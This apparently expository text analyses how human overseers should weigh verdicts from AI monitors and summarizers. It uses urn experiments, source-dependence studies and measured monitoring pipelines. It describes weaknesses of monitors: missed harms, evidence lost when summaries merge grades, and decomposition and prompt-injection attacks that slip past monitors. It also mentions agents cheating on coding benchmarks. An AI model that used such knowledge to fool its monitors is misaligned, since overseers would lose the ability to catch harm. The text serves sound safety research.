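The students gave repeated testimony too much weight, and the online participants gave independent testimony too little. Both results make sense if people judge a second report by how good its source seems. The students thought the second witness seemed as good as the first and gave both the same weight, whereas the online participants gave Alan little or no weight because he seemed a poor source. An overseer with this habit would give too much weight to a capable reviewer that only repeats the flag,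 and too little to a mediocre monitor that read the log.

### How a verdict stops carrying new information

A reviewer that reads the log can still add no information if it also sees the earlier verdict and follows it. Economists call this an information cascade. Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the idea with balls and urns, and Whalen, Griffiths and Buchsbaum (2018) used a version of the task in *Sensitivity to Shared Information in Social Learning*. In the 2018 version, five sixths of the balls in a red urn are red, and five sixths of the balls in a blue urn are blue. Somebody fills a bag from one of the urns, and each person in turn privately draws a ball from the bag and announces which urn they think the balls came from.

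Ann goes first. She draws a red ball and says "red", which is evidence of 5 to 1 for the red urn.

Ben has heard Ann. If his ball is red too, he says "red". If it is blue, the two balls cancel out, and we can assume he goes by his own and says "blue". His "red" therefore shows that he drew a red ball, and the evidence is now 25 to 1.

Cara has heard both of them. If her ball is red, she says "red". If it is blue, the odds fall from 25:1 to 5:1, so she still says "red". Her answer has a likelihood ratio of 1 because it is the same whichever ball she draws.

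Everyone after Cara is in her position, because her answer gave them nothing new. Even if a hundred people in a row said "red", the odds in favour of red would still be 25 to 1, or a 96% chance. If ten people had each drawn a red ball and reported it without hearing the others, the odds would be nearly ten million to one. Everyone in the cascade reasons correctly, but there is a 1 in 36 chance that Ann and Ben both draw the rarer colour, and then everyone after them repeats the mistake.

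The cut-off is less abrupt if people don't always give the more likely answer. If each person picks an answer with a probability equal to their belief in it, somebody who is 80% sure of red says "red" 80% of the time. Ann's "red" then favours red by 2.6 to 1, Ben's by 1.9 to 1 and Cara's by 1.5 to 1, so each agreement still adds evidence, but less than the one before.

A cautious pipeline can start a cascade after a single flag. Suppose a reviewer sees the flag in the running example, reads the log as accurately as the monitor did, and passes on any case with at least a 1% chance of harm. That chance is 76.6% if the reviewer also finds harm and 1.9% if it finds nothing. The reviewer passes the case on either way, so an upheld flag should leave the overseer's estimate at 15.4%. With a 5% threshold, the reviewer would drop the case if it found nothing, so an upheld flag should raise the estimate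 to 76.6%. The overseer therefore needs to know both whether the reviewer read the log and what threshold it used.

### Whether people allow for a shared source

Whalen and colleagues used these urns to test whether people notice when informants depend on each other. In their first experiment, 123 people recruited online heard three informants say that the bag came from the red urn, then drew a blue ball themselves. In one condition, the informants sat in separate rooms and each had their own ball. In another, they each had their own ball but sat at one table and spoke in turn after hearing the others. In the last, they all looked at the same ball.

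If the informants always give the likelier answer, the chance that the majority is right is 96% with separate rooms, 83% when they speak in turn, and 50% when they share a ball. The last figure is 50% because the informants' one red ball cancels the participant's blue one.

Participants allowed for the shared ball, but not clearly for informants who had heard each other. A second experiment found the same pattern. It added conditions in which participants heard directly from only one of the informants, which is closer to the position of an overseer who sees only the last report. In a third experiment, Whalen and colleagues changed the task so that the correct answers would differ more between conditions, and participants allowed for both kinds of dependence.

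More recent experiments were less encouraging. In *Naïve information aggregation in human social learning*, Fränken, Valentin and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge whether two thirds of the fish on their planet were blue or two thirds were red. Over ten rounds, each player occasionally caught a fish in private and saw other players' earlier answers on a seven-point scale. The researchers then compared how well several models predicted each person's answers. The naive model treats every other player's answer as independent evidence, while the dependence-sensitive model accounts for which answers could have come from copying. Both models predicted answers better when they included a tendency to repeat one's own last answer, and the table gives the results for those versions.

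| Experiment | People | Naive model fits best | Dependence-sensitive model fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated partners, all conditions | 146 | 48% | 24% |
| Human partners, dependence known | 21 | 62% | 10% |
| Human partners, dependence not disclosed | 21 | 29% | 29% |

In the experiment with simulated partners, B and C, every participant caught one red fish and saw the same sequence of answers, in which B and C disagreed. If C could see B's answers, C must have caught several red fish to overcome B's influence, so the red planet was more likely. Only 34% of the participants who knew that C could see B's answers chose the red planet.

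In the experiments with human partners, the participant caught a red fish, B caught a blue one, and C later caught a red one. When C could see B's answers, C leaned towards blue at first and tended to become neutral after the red catch. An observer who allows for B's influence can infer from C's neutral answer that C has seen evidence for red, whereas a naive observer would conclude that C knows nothing. Similarly, if a reviewer that reads both a flag and the log would normally defer to the flag, an answer of "unclear" suggests that it found something reassuring in the log.

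The two research teams' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Fränken and colleagues also found an average effect in their first experiment, where people who knew that C could see B gave significantly redder answers. After fitting models to individuals, they concluded that a minority of participants produced this effect. Whalen and colleagues compared groups of participants, and groups can differ on average even if most people in them ignore dependence.

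The tasks also differed in difficulty. Whalen's participants made one judgement, and the informants said plainly what they had seen and heard (one who spoke in turn said "I agree with Sue"). Fränken's participants had to follow two players for ten rounds and work out what each must have caught. The size of the correction also matters. Whalen's participants clearly noticed the shared ball, which should have lowered their answers from 96% to 50%, but not the sequential testimony, which should have lowered them only to 83%. Answers from real people are also noisier than simulated ones, which may have hidden the dependence in Fränken's later experiments. Neither group of researchers varied these features one at a time, and the samples were small: 62% and 10% of 21 people are 13 and 2 people.

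Ignoring dependence did not always make answers worse. When Fränken's human players didn't know who could see whom, the dependence-sensitive model favoured the wrong planet on average, because it assumed that B and C had reasoned correctly. The participants' average answer slightly favoured the right planet, though fewer than half of them chose it outright.

An overseer's problem can be simpler than those in either of these experiments, because a reviewer that reads only the flag has no evidence of its own. Fränken and colleagues give an everyday example in which two coworkers recommend a new coffee shop, but one has only heard about it from the other. Most people would presumably discount the secondhand recommendation if they knew that. But the experiments give little reason to expect the same discount from an overseer who isn't told what the reviewer read.

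### Correct majorities that look divided

A panel of independent monitors avoids both copying and cascades, but its reports will often conflict. According to Condorcet's jury theorem (1785), the majority of a group of independent advisers becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, provided each is right more often than not. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that disagreement within the group also becomes almost certain.

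If five independent advisers are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time, but at least one adviser disagrees with the others 67% of the time. A user who treats any disagreement as a sign of failure would therefore distrust the panel in two thirds of cases, even though the majority would be right in more than 90% of those cases.

The way a panel splits is more informative than whether it splits at all. If all the advisers are equally accurate, only the margin between the two sides affects the odds, as with the surplus chips in Edwards's urns. The final column of the table applies this to five monitors that each catch 80% of harmful logs and flag 20% of harmless ones, at the running example's base rate of 1%. Each vote in the margin multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2, or 4.

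| Vote | How often, if both answers are equally likely | Majority is right | Chance of harm if the majority says "harmful" and the base rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 33% | 99.9% | 91% |
| 4–1 | 42% | 98.5% | 39% |
| 3–2 | 26% | 80% | 4% |

A 3–2 vote is no stronger evidence than one adviser's opinion, so it is reasonable to trust it less. When harm is rare, even a 4–1 vote for "harmful" is more likely to be wrong than right. The 94% figure describes the panel's overall performance and is a poor guide to whether any one alarm is correct.

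Sasahara and colleagues define visible dissent more strictly, as at least two votes on each side. Five advisers who are each 80% accurate split this way 26% of the time. With 20 advisers who are each 90% accurate, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but the panel still visibly splits 61% of the time. If accuracy is below 80%, a large enough panel will split at least as often as its majority is right. This happens with 14 advisers at 70% accuracy and with six at 60%.

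This analysis is theoretical, and it assumes without testing that people find larger splits harder to deal with. Sasahara and colleagues cite some evidence from a 2026 experiment by Tsuchiya and Baba, in which people received advice from several AI systems. People were less likely to conform to the majority when one system disagreed, and wider disagreement confused them.

Less disagreement among advisers can be a bad sign, because it may mean that their errors are correlated. In Sasahara and colleagues' simulation of 14 advisers, each 70% accurate, the panel was visibly split in 95% of cases when the advisers were independent, but in only 63% when their errors were strongly correlated. All 14 would be wrong together about once in 20 million cases if independent, and about once in 66 if strongly correlated. A user could not tell a unanimous wrong vote from a unanimous correct one. People may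 not allow for this correlation. Sasahara and colleagues cite experiments by Fehrler, Hochleitner and Janas (2026) in which both individuals and small groups often treated correlated signals as independent.

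## Experiments with sources of unknown reliability

The soldiers in Johnson's study knew that an informant told the truth 60% of the time. An overseer seldom knows how accurate a monitor is, and so has to use a single report to judge both the log and the monitor.

### Averaging over what the monitor might be

The standard method is to list what the source might be, decide how likely each possibility is, and average the hit rates and false-alarm rates, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose an overseer thinks a new monitor is equally likely to be good or useless. A good one has the rates from the running example, a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. A useless one flags half of all logs at random, so both rates are 50%. The average hit rate is then 70% and the average false-alarm rate is 27.5%, which gives a flag a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. At a base rate of 1%, one flag raises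 the probability of harm to 2.5%.

It's tempting to average the final answers instead. A flag justifies 15.4% if the monitor is good and 1% if it is useless, and the midpoint is 8.2%. This is too high because the flag also changes the chance that the monitor is good. Harm is rare and a good monitor raises few false alarms, so it flags only 5.85% of logs, while a useless one flags 50%. After one flag,

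$$P(\text{good}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{0.5\times 0.0585}{0.5\times 0.0585+0.5\times 0.50}=10.5\%$$

Weighting 15.4% by 10.5% and 1% by 89.5% gives 2.5% again. A clearance instead raises the chance that the monitor is good to 65% and lowers the chance of harm to 0.4%.

An alarm about a rare event lowers the chance that its source is good only if a bad source would raise such alarms more often than a good one. If a useless monitor flagged 5% of logs at random instead of 50%, a flag would slightly raise the chance that the monitor is good, to 54%, and the chance of harm would be 8.8%. So the overseer needs some idea of both how the monitor might fail and how likely it is to fail.

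The overseer can learn part of this without checking any verdicts. If the monitor flags one log out of ten, the chance that it is good rises from 50% to 97%, because a monitor that flags half of all logs would rarely flag so few. But the overseer could hardly use ten logs to tell a good monitor from one that flags 5% at random, since both flag about the same number. To tell those two apart, someone would have to check whether the flags were correct.

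Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, describe a person who doubts the stated reliability of a source. If the person's trust is τ, each rate they use is

$$\tau\times\text{stated rate}+(1-\tau)\times\text{fallback rate}$$

where the fallback rate is what they expect if the statement is wrong. With complete trust, a flag from a monitor with rates of 90% and 5% is worth the same as one from a monitor with rates of 9% and 0.5%. With 50% trust and a fallback of 50% for both rates, the first flag has a likelihood ratio of 2.5 and the second only 1.2. The rarer a signal is supposed to be, the more of its occurrences come from the fallback. Noor and Yang's example is an email from a work acquaintance asking for money, a request so unlikely that it suggests a scam.

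They also cite an experiment by Hu (2026) in which 95% of participants behaved as though they did not fully trust the information they received. Some of the conservatism in urn experiments might therefore be reasonable doubt about what the experimenter told people. But such doubt can't explain the soldiers' answers about poor informants, because it would have lowered their odds, which were too high.

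### Sources that might be accurate or inaccurate

*Learning from Unknown Information Sources* (Liang, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which people received information from sources whose accuracy might be high or low. The correct response is to treat such a source as having medium accuracy. For instance, if two outcomes are equally likely and a source is equally likely to be right 90% or 50% of the time, its report should raise the chance of the outcome it names to 70%. People can't tell from the report whether the source is good or bad, because both kinds are equally likely to make it. Participants changed their beliefs less than they should have, especially after good news.

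Liang explains the pattern with two attitudes towards uncertainty about a source's accuracy. People are insensitive to this uncertainty, which weakens their reaction to any report. They are also averse to it, so they lean towards whichever possibility is worse for them, suspecting that good news comes from a poor source and bad news from an accurate one. Aversion therefore adds to the under-reaction to good news and partly offsets the under-reaction to bad news.

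Liang found the same pattern in share prices, treating analysts with no forecasting record as the sources of unknown reliability. Prices reacted less to these analysts' earnings forecasts, particularly when the forecasts were good news. New analysts may also be less accurate, in which case investors would be right to discount their forecasts. Lower accuracy wouldn't explain the larger discount for good news, though, unless new analysts also tend to be too optimistic.

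An "all clear" is the closest thing to good news in monitoring. Discounting one that arrives on its own makes little difference, because it can lower the chance of harm from about 1% to 0.1% at most. Discounting matters more when the all clear follows a flag. Suppose the monitor from the running example flags a log, and a second monitor, which may be good or useless, reads the log independently and clears it. The chance of harm should fall from 15.4% to 7.0%. An overseer who assumed the second monitor was useless would keep the estimate at 15.4% and continue investigating cases that the evidence had made less urgent.

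However, the participants in Liang's experiment were valuing bets, so good news meant more money for them. A flag might be good news to an overseer whose job is to catch misbehaving agents, but bad news to one who has to justify stopping an expensive job. It is not known whether overseers discount clearances more than flags.

### Signals that are hard to interpret

Epstein and Halevy (2023), in *Hard-to-Interpret Signals*, ran a similar experiment at about the same time. An urn held ten balls, either nine red and one black or the reverse, with equal probability. Each participant chose a colour and could win $20 if a ball of that colour came out. Epstein and Halevy asked participants what chance of winning a simple lottery would be as good as the bet, whereas Liang had asked what sure sum of money a bet was worth to them.

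Participants then received a signal, the colour of a ball from a second urn, which had the same contents as the first plus equal numbers of extra red and black balls. For one group, the researchers added five of each colour, so the signal had a known accuracy of 70%. For the other group, they added either none or 45 of each and did not say how likely each was. A red signal raises the chance of red in the first urn to 82% if there are no extra balls, but only to 53% if there are 90.

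Participants gave one value before the signal, one for a favourable signal and one for an unfavourable signal. The two signals are equally likely, so the average of the last two values equals the first for anyone who follows Bayes' rule. This holds whatever the person believes about the number of extra balls, so the researchers didn't need to know those beliefs.

Of the 154 people recruited, Epstein and Halevy analysed 129 whose answers were coherent enough to interpret. About 50% of those with the known signal came within 2.5 percentage points of the rule, compared with 32% of those with the ambiguous signal. Two thirds of the difference came from people whose average fell below their first value, as it would for someone who always assumed the less welcome interpretation. The result was similar when the researchers included all 154 people.

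In both experiments, people reacted too little when they didn't know how accurate a signal was, but the results differ on which signals people discounted most. If the two versions of the second urn are equally likely, a favourable ambiguous signal should raise the chance to about 68% and an unfavourable one should lower it to about 32%. One participant was close to 68%, and 75% of the others were below it. Three were close to 32%, and 97% of the others were above it. Under-reaction was therefore more common for bad news, the reverse of Liang's result.

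The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because these percentages measure how many people reacted too little, not by how much. Epstein and Halevy also point out that a participant could reasonably have thought the 100-ball urn was more likely, which would make a weak reaction to either signal correct. That would explain the general under-reaction, but not a difference between good and bad news.

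The two studies also disagree about whether people's reactions to uncertain accuracy are related to how they value bets with uncertain odds. An earlier version of Liang's work, the 2020 thesis *Learning from unknown information sources*, found no link, while Epstein and Halevy found one. Among people given the ambiguous signal, half of those who valued the original two-stage bet at about its true odds of 50% also followed the updating rule, compared with 16% of the rest. But the group given the known signal showed a similar link (70% against 30%), so this may reflect a general ability to handle probabilities more than an attitude towards uncertain sources.

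Unknown accuracy also matters less for choices than for degrees of belief. Sanchez's undergraduate thesis, *Ambiguity in Social Learning* (2017), used a version of Anderson and Holt's cascade game in which players sometimes did not know how accurate their private signals were. Not knowing had little or no effect on their choices. In theory it should have had none, because the same answer is more likely to be right whatever the exact accuracy. An overseer choosing between two actions may likewise need to know only whether the chance of harm is above some threshold, but when harm is rare, that often depends on the monitor's accuracy.

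### An AI source with and without stated accuracy

These sources were urns and invented informants, but Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) used a real AI model in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*. (DGP stands for data-generating process, which links the truth to the message.) In each of 160 rounds, participants saw a photograph of a face and estimated the chance that the person was over 21. They then saw the model's verdict, "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their estimate.

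The researchers told 189 participants nothing about the model's accuracy. They told the other 188 that it was right about 76% of the time overall, about 83% for people over 21 and about 70% for people under 21. The two groups revised their answers in much the same way. When asked afterwards how often the model had been right, the informed group said 68% on average and the uninformed group 67%.

This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to correct overseers' trust by publishing error rates, but the test was limited because the uninformed group's guess was already close to the truth. Disclosure might have had more effect if the model had been right 55% of the time.

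In both groups, people changed their answers most when the model contradicted a firm opinion. Among answers that began at 10% or lower, a verdict of "Over 21" raised the average from 2.5% to 31.8%. The model's stated rates give this verdict a likelihood ratio of 0.83/0.30, or 2.8, which would justify a rise only to about 6.6%. Some of the extra change was sensible, because participants' first answers were on the right side of 50% only 62% of the time. An overseer whose starting figure of 1% comes from counts of past cases should adjust it less, and should also consider whether the flag is evidence that the monitor is unreliable.

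### Revising belief in the claim and the source together

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a simple model of this joint revision in 2003. A reliable source always reports the truth, and an unreliable one makes its report at random. If r is the chance that the source is reliable, p the chance that the claim is true, and a the chance that an unreliable source would assert it anyway, then after the source asserts the claim,

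$$P(\text{reliable}\mid\text{report})=\frac{rp}{rp+(1-r)a}$$

Trust rises if p is greater than a and falls if p is smaller. Bovens and Hartmann take a claim with a 30% chance of being true and sources with a 50% chance of being reliable, and set a to 50%. Several independent sources that assert the claim then have the following effect.

| Sources asserting the claim | Chance that the claim is true | Chance that the first source is reliable |
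|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 50% |
| One | 56% | 37.5% |
| Two | 79% | 53% |
| Three | 92% | 61% |

The first report makes the claim more believable but lowers trust in its source. When other sources agree, trust in the first source recovers, although it has reported nothing new. Recovery takes longer when the claim is rarer. At the 1% base rate of the running example, trust in the first monitor would fall to 2% after one flag, and it would take flags from six independent monitors to bring that trust back above 50%.

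Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, tested whether people's judgements follow this U-shape. In the first of two experiments, 100 people read that the British stock market has historically had a 5% chance of crashing in any six-month period. They still put the chance at 32% on average. Three economists then said, one after another, that they were completely certain of a crash. After each report, participants judged how likely a crash was and how reliable each economist was.

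After the first economist predicted a crash, participants trusted that economist less, even though their belief in the crash rose. Their trust recovered as the other two economists agreed. Participants revised their opinion of the first economist as much as their opinions of the later ones, so they weren't just rating whoever had spoken last. When biologists predicted growth in Norway's salmon population, which most participants already expected, trust in the biologists rose slightly. A second experiment with another 100 people gave the same results.

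Madsen and colleagues then told participants that the experts had all attended the same school and followed the same theories. In the first experiment, the school was described as either excellent or poor. Belief in the crash fell in both cases, but it fell further when the school was poor. This leaves open whether people were reacting to the shared background or to the school's reputation. In the second experiment, the researchers did not reveal the school's quality, and they told a comparison group that the experts had attended different schools. The researchers conclude that people also revised their beliefs appropriately when a shared weakness was only a possibility.

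Fränken's participants mostly ignored dependence, but they had to work out for themselves how one player had influenced another. In this experiment, the researchers stated the connection and then asked for a new judgement, which strongly hinted that the connection mattered. They also tested only whether judgements moved in the right direction, so people who corrected far too little would still have counted as correct.

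How large the correction should be depends on what the sources share. Monitors built on the same model are like experts from the same school, since a weakness in the model could make all of them unreliable. The table below extends Bovens and Hartmann's example of three agreeing sources to two such cases.

| What the three sources share | Chance that the claim is true | Chance that the first source is reliable |
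|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92% | 61% |
| All are reliable or all unreliable, but unreliable ones err separately | 79% | 71% |
| All are reliable or all unreliable, and unreliable ones make the same errors | 56% | 37.5% |

In the last row, three reports provide exactly as much evidence as one. In the middle row, belief in the claim falls but trust in the sources rises, because three sources all reporting at random would seldom agree. An overseer who learns that three monitors use the same model should therefore always be less sure of harm, but needs to know whether the monitors tend to make the same mistakes before deciding how much to trust them.

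### Learning which source is better without feedback

An overseer might hope to learn over time which monitor to trust. Jaeger, Lauris and colleagues (2011), in *The costs and benefits of memory conformity*, studied whether people can do this when nobody tells them the right answers. Participants studied lists of words and then judged whether each test word was old or new. Before most of the test words, they saw an answer that they believed came from one or both of two earlier students. When only one student's answer appeared, one student was right 75% of the time and the other 50%, which is chance, but the researchers did not tell participants this.

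The 21 people analysed were right about 71.5% of the time without help, 76.5% with the better student's answer and 72.5% with the random student's. Although the random student's answers made little difference to accuracy, people had not learned to ignore them. They were about ten percentage points more likely to answer "old" when the random student's answer was "old" than when it was "new". The random student's influence was not significantly smaller than the better student's, although a moderate difference could have gone undetected in such a small sample.

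Jaeger and colleagues suggest that people followed either student mainly when they were unsure, a strategy the researchers call low-confidence outsourcing. Without help, participants were right only 58% of the time on words they felt they were guessing. Following a random answer on those words lowers accuracy only slightly, while following one that is right 75% of the time raises it much more. The strategy can therefore improve accuracy even if people don't know which source is better.

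Participants could judge the students only by how often each student's answers matched their own memory. A participant who was right 71.5% of the time would agree with the better student on about 61% of words and with the random one on 50%. That is roughly one extra agreement in every ten words, which is hard to notice during a memory test. Even so, 57% of participants later picked out the better student and none picked the worse. The question was about words for which both students' answers appeared, and the better student was always right on those. Noticing the difference did not stop the random student from influencing participants' answers when the better student's were on the screen.

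In a second experiment, the worse student was right only 25% of the time. Choosing the opposite of this student's answers would have been as useful as following the better student. The 34 participants relied less on the worse student, but only five tended to go against that student's answers.

Relying on a source when unsure is much riskier for an overseer than it was for these participants. Half of the words in their test were old, so following a random source was hardly worse than guessing. When 1% of logs are harmful, an overseer who treats every log as harmless is right 99% of the time, whereas one who follows a monitor that flags half of all logs at random is right 50% of the time. The participants could also compare a source's answers with their own memory, which gave them a weak guide to its reliability. An overseer who reads only the last summary has no memory of the log to compare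 with the monitor's verdict.

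## Measurements of AI monitoring pipelines and their summaries

An overseer who doesn't know how accurate a monitor is can look for measurements. Since 2025, researchers have measured how often monitors catch harmful runs, what happens when one model summarizes or verifies another's output, and how much different automated verdicts overlap. People appear in these studies only to check the machines' output, so the studies can help an overseer work out how much weight a report deserves, but they can't show how much weight overseers would give it.

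### How hierarchical summarization works

Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, describe how Anthropic watched for misuse after it let Claude operate computers in October 2024. The method has four steps:

1. A model summarizes each interaction, meaning one prompt and Claude's response to it. This turns up to hundreds of thousands of tokens (word fragments) of text and images into a few hundred. The summary covers what the user wanted, any effects in the real world, and details such as the language used.
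2. A model reads up to several hundred of these intermediate summaries, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report lists the types of use and possible harms, and it cites representative interactions.
3. The model also assigns a harm tier, following written definitions and examples. The tier determines which reports go to human reviewers.
4. A reviewer reads the report. If it seems to show a violation, the reviewer opens the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

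The second step can reveal harms that no single interaction shows. A request to click a button on a website could be part of a software test or of a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks, and only the pattern across interactions distinguishes them. Anthropic also told the model to flag obvious harms that its list did not explicitly cover, and it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives.

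The reports form a chain until the fourth step, when the reviewer goes back to the originals. The model that wrote the report also chose its citations, so they will tend to support its conclusions. The random sample partly checks that choice.

Anthropic staff compared intermediate summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the original interactions. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether there was harm. These are good results, but they don't include the hit rate and false-alarm rate that an overseer needs. Suppose ten of 10,000 interactions were harmful, and one in 200 summaries of harmless interactions described a harm that never happened. There would be about 50 false mentions of harm and at most ten true ones, so no more than 17% of the mentions would be true.

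At those rates, a report on 200 interactions would draw on about eight inaccurate summaries. These errors hardly matter for detecting a click farm, where the evidence is spread over many interactions, but one inaccurate summary could omit a dangerous request or describe one that was never made.

The reports on overall patterns are harder to check because they contain more inference. Sumers and colleagues found them highly reliable in practice, but the reviewers opened the originals only when a report seemed to show a violation. This check was therefore much better at finding false alarms than missed harms.

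### Whether summaries help monitors

*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested hierarchical summarization on a benchmark of 52 harmful computer tasks, such as disabling a firewall or deleting system logs. The ordinary monitor judged each run step by step and flagged it if any step seemed malicious. With Claude 4 Sonnet as the agent, this monitor caught 76.9% of the tasks when it ran on Claude 4 Sonnet and 75.0% when it ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Summarization raised both figures, with a larger gain for Claude 4 Sonnet. The abstract puts the improvement at no more than 4%, or about two tasks, but it mentions only the older models, so the gain with Claude 4 Sonnet may be larger.

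Changing what the monitor could read made a bigger difference. The table gives the share of harmful cases that each monitor caught without summarization, averaged over nine agents. The last column covers tests in which the agents received simple harmful requests, such as one for a fake news story, instead of computer tasks.

| Monitor | Agent's actions only | Actions, instruction and reasoning | Simple harmful requests |
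|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 68% | 76% | 94% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58% | 72% | 91% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65% | 78% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 81% | 94% |

In one task, the agent copied a user's pictures to an upload folder. The monitor that saw only the commands judged the task harmless. The monitor that also saw the instruction, which asked for a stealthy transfer, and the agent's reasoning judged it malicious. A summary that listed the commands and left out the reason for them could cause the same mistake. The extra information occasionally hurt, as when a monitor read the agent's account of overheating a processor and took it for a legitimate stress test. (The first column also leaves out tasks where the agent refused at once, so the two conditions don't cover exactly the same tasks.)

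Tian and colleagues tested the monitors only on harmful tasks, so these figures are hit rates, and a monitor that flagged everything would score 100%. If 1% of tasks are harmful, a flag from a monitor with a 77% hit rate means a 13.5% chance of harm when the false-alarm rate is 5%, but only a 1.5% chance when it is 50%. Summarization may have raised the hit rate just by making the monitor more likely to flag any task, and results from harmful tasks alone cannot rule this out.

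Summaries can also help people decide what to read. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a tool in which a model summarizes each action an agent takes, leaving out project-specific details. The tool places similar actions near each other on a map and highlights those that are unusually common in one group of runs, such as one model's runs on a benchmark. A reviewer clicks on a highlighted point to see the original action. Zhong and colleagues calculated how many actions a reviewer following the tool's suggested order would have to read to reach the first clear case of cheating.

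| Coding benchmark | Full tool | Without summaries | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 8 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | 3 | 31 | 29 |

Replacing the models that wrote and compared the summaries with weaker ones made little difference: the first case appeared at positions 2, 2 and 4. This is probably because the summaries are used only to sort the actions. A poor summary may send the reviewer to an uninteresting action, but the reviewer still judges the action itself. In the running example, the overseer sees only the summary, so any error in it directly affects the overseer's judgement.

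### What a summary can lose without being wrong

An accurate summary can still discard evidence. In a variation on the running example, the monitor gives three grades instead of two verdicts. It grades harmful logs "high" with probability 0.6, "medium" with probability 0.3 and "low" with probability 0.1. For harmless logs, the probabilities are 0.02, 0.08 and 0.90. A summarizer then reports both "high" and "medium" as "flagged". With 10,000 logs and a base rate of 1%, the counts are as follows.

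| Report | Harmful logs | Harmless logs | Likelihood ratio | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 198 | 30 | 23% |
| Medium | 30 | 792 | 3.75 | 3.6% |
| Low | 10 | 8,910 | 0.11 | 0.1% |
| "Flagged" (high or medium) | 90 | 990 | 9 | 8.3% |

The summarizer made no mistakes, since every log it labeled "flagged" had a grade of high or medium. But the overseer can no longer tell logs with a 23% chance of harm from logs with a 3.6% chance. With the grades, an overseer who has time to read 258 logs could read all the "high" ones and find 60 harmful logs. Reading 258 "flagged" logs chosen at random would turn up about 21.

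A common way of scoring monitors, averaging their success rates on harmful and harmless logs, would miss this loss. The best average is 90% both with the three grades and with "flagged" alone. This average weights the two kinds of log equally, although harmless logs are 99 times as common. Sumers and colleagues' method avoids some of the loss by attaching a harm tier to the written summary.

Like grades, hedges such as "possibly" and "almost certainly" show how strong a finding is, so a summarizer that drops them makes strong and weak findings look alike. The evidence that language models drop hedges is indirect. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a paper on how models describe risk, reviews several earlier findings. Ulmer and colleagues (2025) found that models make limited use of hedges because they favour sounding helpful and decisive. Harsha and colleagues (2023) found that models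 reported an average confidence of 94% in their explanations, regardless of quality. Jackson and colleagues (2025) found that models were less likely to explain probabilities when the scenario was more severe.

In those studies, the models expressed their own uncertainty, which is a different task from passing on a monitor's "possibly". A summarizer could copy a hedge word for word. But if the effect of severity carries over to summaries, summarizers would be most likely to drop hedges from reports of serious harm, where a false alarm might lead an overseer to shut down important work.

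### How often current monitors are wrong

Until 2026, monitors were hard to compare because researchers tested them on different attacks and scored them differently. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) built about 6,200 transcripts with two kinds of attack. In a decomposition attack, a user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides a harmful instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email.

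The monitors gave each message a suspicion score from 1 to 10. Pramod and colleagues set the flagging threshold so that each monitor flagged at most 10% of harmless transcripts, and counted how many harmful transcripts it flagged. They also checked whether the first flag came at the right time, between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the action that completed the attack. The table shows four ways of using the open model Gemma 4 as a monitor.

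| What the monitor reads and judges | Decomposition: flagged | Decomposition: flagged at the right time | Injection: flagged | Injection: flagged at the right time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message; the agent's action | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| Whole conversation; the intent behind the tasks | 96% | 17% | – | – |
| Whole conversation; the agent's action | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
| Quotes that another model selected | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

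The second monitor has no results for injection because its false alarm rate stayed above 10%. Even at its strictest usable threshold, it flagged 63% of the harmless transcripts. Those transcripts contained the same malicious instructions as the harmful ones, but the agent had ignored the instructions. Flagging every transcript that contains an attack therefore produces false alarms, which a monitor can avoid by checking whether the agent did what the attack asked.

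The third monitor has a higher hit rate than the invented monitor in the running example, but up to twice its false-alarm rate. If it flags exactly 10% of harmless cases, its flag has a likelihood ratio of 9.4 for decomposition attacks. At a base rate of 1%, a flagged case then has an 8.7% chance of being harmful, compared with 15.4% for the invented monitor. A stricter threshold would make each flag stronger evidence but miss more attacks.

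The last row of the table describes a short chain in which one model selects quotes from the conversation and a second model scores them. This did about as well as reading the whole conversation. In the running example, adding a reviewer who sees only the verdict weakened the evidence considerably. Quotes let the second model judge some of the original record directly, so a chain that passes on quotes can lose much less evidence than one that passes on verdicts. Pramod and colleagues cite work by Arike and colleagues (2026), who proposed this design after finding that monitors often do better when they see less.

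Most of the badly timed flags on decomposition attacks came too early, many of them on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. The researchers count these as errors because stopping an agent too soon disrupts its work. In a chain, the monitor's explanation of an early flag would also describe the preparation and not the harm, so a reviewer who read only that explanation might reasonably drop a flag that was right about the run as a whole.

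False alarms were much more common when an agent refused a harmful request. Pramod and colleagues made versions of the harmful decomposition transcripts in which the agent instead refused at the point where it had originally begun to do harm. Monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of these versions on most of the ten models tested. With a hit rate of 94%, a monitor is only two or three times as likely to flag a harmful transcript as a refusal. A flagged refusal is a false alarm for an overseer looking for misbehaving agents, but one looking for malicious users would want to know about the request.

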